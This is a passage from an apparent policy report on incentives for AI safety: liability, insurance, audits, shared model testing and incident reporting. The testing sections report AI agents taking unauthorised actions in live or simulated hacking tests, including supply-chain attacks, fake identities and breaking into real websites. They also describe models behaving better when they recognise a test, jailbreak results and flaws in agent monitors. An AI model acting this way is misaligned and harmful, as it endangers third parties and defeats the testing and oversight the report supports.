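| Company releases now | 12 | 7 |

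Releasing now earns a company more whatever its rival does, so both release and each earns 7, though both would prefer that they both wait and earn 10 each. An expected fine of 3 for releasing early reduces the bottom row to 9 and 4, so both companies wait and neither pays the fine. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule that it wouldn't follow by itself. This helps explain why, as Axios reports, employees asked the government to get involved, blaming "intense competitive pressure" for their companies' inability to slow down alone.

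Agreements between companies might achieve the same thing, but they may break competition law. A memo from the research institute LawAI, published alongside its *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, identifies Section 708 of the Defense Production Act as a possible way round this. The section gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for actions under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. The memo suggests such agreements could cover safety standards or the pace at which training runs grow.

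### Liability

Negligence rules make a company pay for harm if it failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability makes it pay even if it was careful. In principle the company then compares the cost of a precaution with the damage the precaution would prevent, and no regulator has to specify the precaution.

Private claims can cost developers far more than today's safety fines. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and that its insurance didn't cover all of it. That is 1,500 times California's maximum safety fine for one violation. The claimants in that case could show that Anthropic had copied their books, but someone harmed by a cyberattack may never find out which model helped the attacker.

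Liability is also a weaker incentive when the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. Suppose skipping a safeguard adds a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth up to that much to society. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. If it could pay no more than that, its own expected loss would be only $147 million, and it would gain by skipping a safeguard that cost $200 million.

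This example makes liability look somewhat weaker than it is. OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the owners of a leading developer have much more to lose than its cash. But they can lose only what their shares are worth, so a disaster ten times as bad as one that wiped out the company would cost them no more.

LawAI's report on insurance recommends strict liability for some AI harms and larger punitive damages for risks too big to insure. When a company's model causes a small accident, a court can use such damages to charge the company for the larger disaster of the same kind that it risked. In the example above, the company could never pay $853 billion of the damage. If about 100 smaller accidents happen for every disaster, adding $8.5 billion to the damages for each accident would restore the incentive. But nobody knows the real ratio, and the US Supreme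 Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, so a small accident is unlikely to support an award that large.

Franzen reports that Anthropic considers it unclear whether contractual limits on liability will hold up when an AI agent causes harm. The new safety laws don't settle this. New York's law gives victims no right to sue under it, and a developer may still argue that someone else was responsible.

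### Insurance

An insurer that pays for accidents has a good reason to prevent them. It can inspect companies, charge careless ones more, or refuse to cover a company until it fixes a problem. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect the boilers they covered.

Insurers are expanding AI cover in some policies and may restrict it in others. Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering similar policies through Lloyd's of London. These policies mostly protect businesses that sell or use AI against ordinary failures. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers are preparing to exclude AI risk from their policies. Most existing policies don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is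 covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this could lead to disputed claims.

An insurer that broadly excludes AI from its policies loses its reason to care about AI safety. Such exclusions may also deter careful businesses from using AI. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty". Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that government measures could create a healthy insurance market that speeds up adoption.

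Insurers have good reason to be cautious because many of their customers rely on the same few models. Suppose 1,000 businesses each face a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their losses are independent, an insurer can expect to pay for about ten of them, or $100 million, and the total won't vary much. If a single flaw in one model would hit all of them together, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of losing $10 billion. It must hold enough money to cover that bad year and may know very little about how likely it is.

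Anthropic told investors that a severe enough incident could exceed the whole insurance industry's ability to pay. LawAI recommends compulsory insurance for some AI uses, which would at least stop companies from saving money by going without it. For larger losses, legislators could copy American nuclear law. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and all the operators share any cost above that coverage, up to a limit. The combined cover is about $16 billion. This gives every operator a reason to worry about the least careful one, which would be useful in AI too. A pool of that size wouldn't cover a trillion-dollar disaster, and the handful of frontier developers would have to accept paying for a rival's mistakes.

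### Safe harbours and lighter supervision

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claims if it follows approved practices. Texas's AI law includes one, which gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with a federal framework for managing AI risk. This rewards precautions without requiring a regulator to catch violators, and gives companies more certainty about what the law requires.

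A safe harbour can keep protecting companies from lawsuits after the approved practices have gone out of date. A company that discovers a new risk then has less reason to deal with it. A better safe harbour would expire when the company substantially changes the model and would not protect a company that ignored a danger it knew about. Even so, the protection is worth only as much as the liability it removes, so it gives a company little additional reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway.

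The EU offers a milder reward. When the Commission fines a developer, it must take into account any commitments the developer made in a code of practice. It has also promised a lighter administrative burden to companies that sign. Most leading American developers signed the Code, which suggests that the offer has some value, though they may have signed mainly to avoid arguing with the Commission about other ways to comply. A signature by itself is poor evidence of safety, so the Commission would do better to reduce paperwork for companies with good audit results and keep inspecting the rest closely.

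### Government contracts, computing and research money

Governments can reward safety through what they buy. OpenAI, for example, has proposed barring federal agencies from using unevaluated systems. The effect on a developer depends on how much it wants government business. Private gatekeepers may have more influence. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those three required an evaluation, few developers could ignore it, but all three also compete with the companies they would be judging.

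Officials can also use purchasing power against companies that set safety limits. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The legal fight continued as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. Other companies would reasonably conclude that safety conditions can lose them contracts. Procurement works as a safety incentive only if its conditions are public and don't depend on officials' goodwill.

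Access to public computing is a weaker reward for the largest companies. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which an earlier California State Assembly analysis described as supporting AI research and safety testing. The work depends on later funding (California Legislature, 2025). Such a cluster could attract universities and start-ups, which often can't afford enough computing. It would be little incentive for Anthropic, whose purchase commitments and leases total $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

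Control over private computing would matter much more. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. Countries would need a certified regulatory system before they could import such chips. The proposal would affect developers before training begins, and there are few chipmakers to supervise. But it would not immediately affect a company that already owns its chips, and it assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. The US government's existing power to allocate scarce goods for national defence is an uncertain basis for these controls. The LawAI memo notes that no president had used that power since the Cold War and describes such a use against AI developers as unlikely.

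Subsidies for safety research make safeguards cheaper. They are most useful for research that helps every developer, because a company funding it alone would pay the whole cost and get only part of the benefit. Public programmes are still small. Britain's AI Security Institute started its Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every ten hours in the first half of 2026. More money won't help if companies use it for work they would have done anyway, so funders should favour independent researchers and require them to share the results.

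### Licensing private regulators

Fines, liability and insurance all work better if somebody outside the company can tell what it did. Raising the probability of detection from 10% to 40% deters as much as quadrupling the fine. Governments often lack the staff for this, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed paying private companies to do it. Their "regulatory markets" would work as follows:

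1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable rate of serious accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those results.
3. Every AI developer covered by the law must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules.
4. The private regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or less burdensome ways to achieve the results.
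5. The government checks the results and takes away the licence of any regulator that falls short.

The main attraction of private regulation, as with a voluntary pledge, is speed. A private regulator could also pay engineers competitive salaries, while elected officials would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

The weak point is that a private regulator's results are hard to judge when the harm is rare. Suppose a good regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient one's clients have a 5% chance. The good regulator will get through ten years without a disaster about 90% of the time, and the lenient one about 60% of the time. A clean record for a decade is therefore only weak evidence that a regulator is good. The government would have to inspect the regulators' methods as well, which requires some of the expertise it was hoping to get from them.

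### What legislators have enacted

California came closest with SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will also write procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

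The act is much weaker than a regulatory market, because no developer has to hire a verifier. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version that would have given developers of certified models some protection from liability. In the final version, an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Late amendments also removed a proposed safety commission and the state's task of writing minimum standards.

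The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, still opposed the bill. It objected that the bill doesn't require applicants to have minimum experience or independently validated methods, and doesn't explain who decides which standards count in court. These criticisms are fair, because the system is only valuable if the verifiers are credible. The group also feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves in court, but this is an advantage for anyone who wants more audits.

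Illinois goes further: its AI safety law, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require a yearly outside audit of each large developer's compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have suitable experience and access to all the necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to hire verification organisations, licensed and supervised by the federal government, to audit them. Of these measures, it is the most like Hadfield and Clark's proposal, but Congress has not passed it. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

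### Verifiers paid by their clients

A verifier that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. With so few frontier developers, losing one client could cost a verifier a large share of its business. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on the results of an assessment, which rules out the most blatant form of pressure, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can still hire a more lenient verifier the next.

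The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

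The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and two evaluators may disagree in good faith. But the remedy would fit AI law fairly easily. The New York and Illinois laws, which start to take effect in January 2027, will require large developers to pay assessments that fund the laws' administration (Cooley, 2026). Legislators could raise the assessments, use them to pay the auditors and let the state assign auditors to developers. Random assignment requires a reasonable number of qualified auditors, and there are now very few.

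## Building shared testing capacity

Thresholds, approval rules and outside audits depend on testing frontier models well, which few organisations can do. Good tests are slow and expensive. If every developer and government builds its own, they duplicate the expense and nobody can compare the results.

Some tests also need secret knowledge. The people who know which facts about nuclear weapons are dangerous mostly work for governments and hold security clearances, so Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration in 2025 on a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. A developer that tests its own model just before launch also has a reason to stop looking for problems once the results are acceptable.

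If everyone relies on one shared test, they all miss the same problems, and a widely used test is more likely to leak into training data. It is safer for several testers to share methods, facilities and results than for one tester to do all the work.

### Who does the testing

The main government tester in the United States is CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to models before and after release. In 2025 its staff found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's computer in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

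CAISI also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A developer couldn't credibly compare itself with a rival this way, although CAISI, as a Commerce Department agency, also has an interest in American models doing well. In 2026 the US government was among the first to test GPT-6 Astra, according to the blogger Qiaeru (2026).

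Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025 and found a general-purpose jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. It also gives away Inspect, its testing software, so that others can repeat its tests.

Both institutes belong to an international network of about ten such bodies, formed in November 2024. Its members test the same models together and compare their methods. In July 2025 they did this with AI agents, looking for fraud, hacking and leaks of private information. These exercises are most useful for showing how much small differences in method change the results.

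Many countries have little testing capacity of their own. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. It calls for coordinated tests whose results other countries can compare and review.

Among private evaluators, the nonprofit METR has unusually wide access. METR says it has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and that it gives technical help to the European AI Office. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before the model's release in November 2025 (METR, 2025). Other evaluators specialise, with Irregular testing hacking abilities and SecureBio working on biological risks.

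A government institute can handle classified material and doesn't depend on clients, but a new administration can redirect it or cut its budget. A nonprofit can criticise a company publicly, but it needs that company to give it access.

### Levels of access

What a tester can find out depends on what the developer provides.

| Access | What the tester can learn | What the tester may miss |
|---|---|---|
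| The public product | Whether the safeguards stop ordinary users and skilled attackers | What the model could do for someone who gets past them |
| The model with safeguards off | What the model is able and inclined to do | How well the safeguards work |
| Internal records and staff | How unreleased models perform and how the company uses them | Anything the company doesn't record or won't show |

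A tester with access only to the public product may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless because its safeguards worked during the test. Testing with the safeguards off avoids this mistake but overstates the danger to the public if the safeguards are good. A full assessment needs all three kinds of access.

Testers usually run a closed model on its developer's computers, which may let the developer see the test questions. Running the tests on a public supercomputer, such as Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025 with more than 5,000 advanced chips, could keep the questions secret. But the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, and hackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Until evaluators' security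 is much better, public computing is most useful for testing models whose weights anyone can download.

### Timing, money and publication

Testing a model just before release finds problems late, when executives already have a launch date to keep. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. Testing repeatedly during training would give earlier warning, and evaluators would already have their tools working when the final version arrived.

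*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although developers give it free use of their models. A narrow assessment needn't cost much. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of one person's work. Repeating it twice a year at five companies would require about six full-time staff. Recruiting six people with the right skills and persuading five companies to give them access would be harder than funding the work.

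Testing for every major danger costs far more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it isn't an entirely disinterested judge. Levies on all developers would fund testing with less conflict of interest, and could also pay for auditors.

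Publishing every result would help attackers and rivals, but outsiders would have to take the developer's word if it published nothing. A reasonable compromise is to publish the conclusions with a list of what the developer removed, and to give a government body the full version. METR did part of this for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by reading both the redacted and unredacted drafts, which let it judge what the redactions hid.

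Contracts can also let the developer block publication. Anthropic had this right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but made no redactions. A veto is worse than a right to redact, because after a veto the public may never learn that a critical review existed.

A bad test result from CAISI, AISI or METR cannot by itself stop a release. The testers report their findings to the developer, and sometimes to the public, and the developer decides whether to release the model unless a government intervenes under some other power.

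### The UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI's best-known test of 2026 followed an accident. In 122 attempts at two hacking challenges from July 25 to 28, it found 19 instances of AI agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet, according to its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the classifiers that block hacking. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

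In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to persuade a real volunteer to accept malicious code into an open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

AISI then had to test whether Astra would behave the same way, without giving it the chance to attack anyone. Before Astra's release, AISI ran the tests in Petri, a tool in which language models simulate everything the tested model interacts with. AISI's instructions asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and the classifiers were off again. Astra carried out supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated projects.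 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate of unauthorised attacks for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

AISI measured the 29.2% in a situation in which earlier models had already misbehaved, and it removed a safeguard that customers can't remove. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use. Astra may also have noticed that its surroundings were artificial. A model that suspects a test may behave better to pass it, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt, so the figure could be too low or too high.

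The comparison with earlier models is more useful, and it qualifies OpenAI's finding that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. Both results can be right, because OpenAI summarised many kinds of test and AISI looked closely at one kind of behaviour. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary wouldn't have known that the new model was worse in this respect. Early customers didn't have AISI's result when they started using the model, because AISI published it on September 28, more than three weeks after the release.

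### METR inside Anthropic

METR's study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows what much deeper access can achieve. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff examined training metrics, test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 employees. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

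METR used the internal records to date each model from the day most employees got access to it, which gave a more current picture of progress than release dates would have.

Most of the team agreed that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the underlying estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about the method. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4.

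METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

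Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. METR's central estimate is almost exactly at that threshold. METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, which only someone with inside access could have established.

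Anthropic's redactions removed most of the key evidence, including estimates of progress in algorithms, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That is a good reason in this case, since a report warning about rapid progress shouldn't help rivals achieve it. But the same redactions would suit a company with something embarrassing to hide, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind them.

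Readers can examine and dispute the report's benchmark trend, but they have to take the 80% figure almost entirely on METR's word. METR gives some grounds for trusting its word. It had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and it listed what it couldn't discuss. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

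Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a rough check that doesn't need the secret evidence. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better methods. If compute isn't growing faster, doubling overall progress requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

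√(labour × experimental compute)

If experimental compute stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the labour estimate to about ten times because new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

The agreement is weak evidence, because staff voted by emoji on Slack and different assumptions would change Cotra's answer a lot. A better remedy would be for a second group to see the full report. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should demand the report, and a government institute whose staff have security clearances could review it without publishing Anthropic's methods.

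### Embedding evaluators

Anthropic has started to make this kind of access permanent. In October it gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and sets out conditions for independence, such as holding no shares in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has supported the idea. METR and Redwood Research have already spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified the fixes.

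Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow decisions as managers make them and talk to staff. They could grow too friendly with the people they work beside every day, so rotating them makes sense. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. The company can still require them to redact sensitive findings.

Anthropic has proposed three measurements for such evaluators to monitor: the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents' actions, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind that estimate, so outsiders need to check a sample by hand.

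The third measurement shows the risk of relying on voluntary access. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a company that can cancel part of an audit has some control over what the audit finds.

METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. This hasn't visibly happened so far. METR (2026) called Anthropic's evidence on one risk inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it more access a few months later. But one company's tolerance during a period of public scrutiny offers little protection, and outsiders would find it hard to spot evaluators that softened their criticism to keep access.

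### How tests mislead

Once models can pass a test easily, it still shows that they are dangerous, but not how much more dangerous the next one is. AISI built a practice network called Zero Energy to be much harder than earlier tests. Security specialists had reviewed its design, and nobody had planted a way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after five hours, although AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, 2026). Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had the same problem with its task-based tests in August.

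Misbehaviour is harder to detect when a model behaves differently in tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2%. Evaluators can look for this problem by checking the model's written reasoning for remarks about how it will be graded. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls such remarks "verbalized metagaming". This method misses a model that recognises a test without writing that down. Comparing test results with records of real use should help, but only testers with internal access can do that.

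Even when a model is honest, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still pass 100 trials in a row about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 5%). So testers who see 100 clean trials can't confidently rule out a 3% failure rate, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million tasks.

Competent testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports perfect average scores in two categories of hacking challenge but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But OpenAI's expert-led tests put Astra at the Critical threshold. The testers may have differed in their targets, tools, time or persistence. If Irregular's had been the only test, Astra might have seemed to be below the threshold. A shared standard should require testers to report how many attempts they made, how long each lasted,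 what tools the model had and how much computing power they used.

The July accident also showed that testing itself can be dangerous. Realistic tests need realistic surroundings, but a model with internet access and no safeguards can do real damage. In another case, Irregular's test environment mistakenly gave OpenAI's models internet access, and they broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. A person familiar with the case told Axios that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. AISI has since begun building controls to restrict internet access, along with monitoring that can block an agent as it acts. Testing agreements should settle procedures and safeguards before a test begins.

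### Require tests now, or improve them first?

In November Amodei included testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for American legislation. The case for making them mandatory is that careless developers can stay out of voluntary testing, and cooperative ones can withdraw when the results become inconvenient. A legal requirement would also create steady demand for evaluators' work, which would make it easier to hire and train people.

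Others would improve the tests first. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, argues that powerful AI must be understood and controlled before governments turn to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). Requiring weak tests is risky because companies would train models to pass them, and a pass could reassure customers and courts about a model that nobody properly understands.

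But better tests come largely from testing frontier models. AISI learned how its July setup could fail by running it, and METR could not have measured acceleration without Anthropic's internal data. Waiting for good tests before requiring access would slow the work of improving them. A law could require access first, leave the choice of tests to the institutes, and postpone automatic bans until the tests for a given danger are reliable. It should also stop a developer from cancelling a check halfway through without the regulator's consent.

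## Building a shared incident reporting system

Incidents show what a model does when something goes wrong unexpectedly, rather than in a test that somebody designed. At first, often only the developer knows about them. An incident reporting system gets this information to people who can use it.

Other developers want incident information as a warning before the same thing happens to them, regulators want it to check whether their rules work, and victims want it to find out who is responsible. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI systems lists early warning and accountability among its aims, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

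A candid incident report may explain what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that these details help others prevent the next incident, but also help anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company.

Suppose an incident will cost a company L in claims and penalties if it comes to light. If the company stays silent, there is a probability q that outsiders find out anyway, and it then also pays a penalty S for hiding the incident. A company that cares only about money will report when

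L ≤ q(L + S)

If a company loses $50 million when an incident becomes known (L) and outsiders discover one hidden incident in five, the added penalty for hiding (S) must be at least $200 million to make reporting worthwhile. California's maximum is $1 million, which is far too low. A legislature can also make reporting cheaper. Even with no penalty, a one-in-five chance of losing $50 million costs this company $10 million on average, so it would report if the law cut the loss from prompt reporting below $10 million.

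### How pilots report their mistakes

For 50 years, American aviation has protected people who report safety incidents. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but it had no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

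The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it but asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that people wouldn't trust a reporting programme run by the agency that punishes them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report travels:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA a form, online or by post.
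2. Two analysts read it within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics themselves.
3. If the report describes a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA can send an alert to whoever is able to fix it, leaving out anything that identifies the reporter.
4. The analysts combine reports of the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter to clear up details.
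5. NASA sends the part of the form with the reporter's name back to the reporter, as proof of having reported, and destroys the original.
6. The anonymous version of each report chosen for study goes into a public database.

A pilot can use that proof to avoid a fine or licence suspension. The FAA can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the violation was accidental, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, so it mostly protects people who report near misses.

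The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. In 2023 it received an average of 408 every working day, or 106,087 for the year. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and sent out over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. These totals don't reliably measure how dangerous flying is, because reporting is voluntary and traffic varies. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when far fewer planes were flying.

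NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, but after one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that already met the official standard. NASA also says the reports contributed to the rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Companies are harder to protect this way than pilots because there are only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report wouldn't hide which one it was. Individual employees are in a position more like a pilot's. California accepts reports from members of the public as well as from developers, according to O'Melveny, but it offers nothing like the pilots' waiver.

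### Deciding what to collect

By July 2025, only China and the EU required developers to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have followed, and all of them had to decide what counts as an incident.

A law can define an incident by the harm it causes or by what the AI system did. Harm is easier to recognise, but a rule based on harm produces no reports until somebody gets hurt. Three US agencies focused on the system's behaviour in voluntary guidance published in October 2026. They define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take, compromising the controls its operator relies on. Hoefer notes that such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that fell short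 of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition of a control incident excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, since those need different remedies.

Developers have the best records, so the duty to report usually falls on them. But other people sometimes notice an incident first. For example, an outside laboratory was running the test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. A reporting system should also accept reports from evaluators, victims and employees, and evaluators should probably have a duty to report too.

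A short deadline gives earlier warning, but a company seldom understands an incident within a few days. EU rules for high-risk systems therefore allow an incomplete first report, followed by a full one, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). By contrast, when an agent broke into an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, OpenAI took a month to notify officials, and then emailed an address meant for the general public. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI later apologised for finishing its own investigation before sharing anything.

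Most deadlines start when the company discovers an incident, so they don't make companies discover incidents sooner. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. It could have met a 15-day deadline even though the police had the false tip for more than two months. Companies therefore also need a duty to look for incidents, which means keeping full records of what their agents do and checking those records regularly. The federal guidance recommends logs that are hard to tamper with.

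As with test results, publishing everything would help attackers, so the regulator could publish a summary and send the technical details privately to other developers. Someone also has to judge which reports matter, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include this among the choices California still has to make. The aviation system's specialist staff can handle hundreds of reports a day, but the records of a large group of AI agents take much longer to read than a pilot's account.

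### What the rules require now

| Rules | What developers report | Deadline | Who receives it | Known reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with model weights; catastrophic harm; some deception by models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | None made public |
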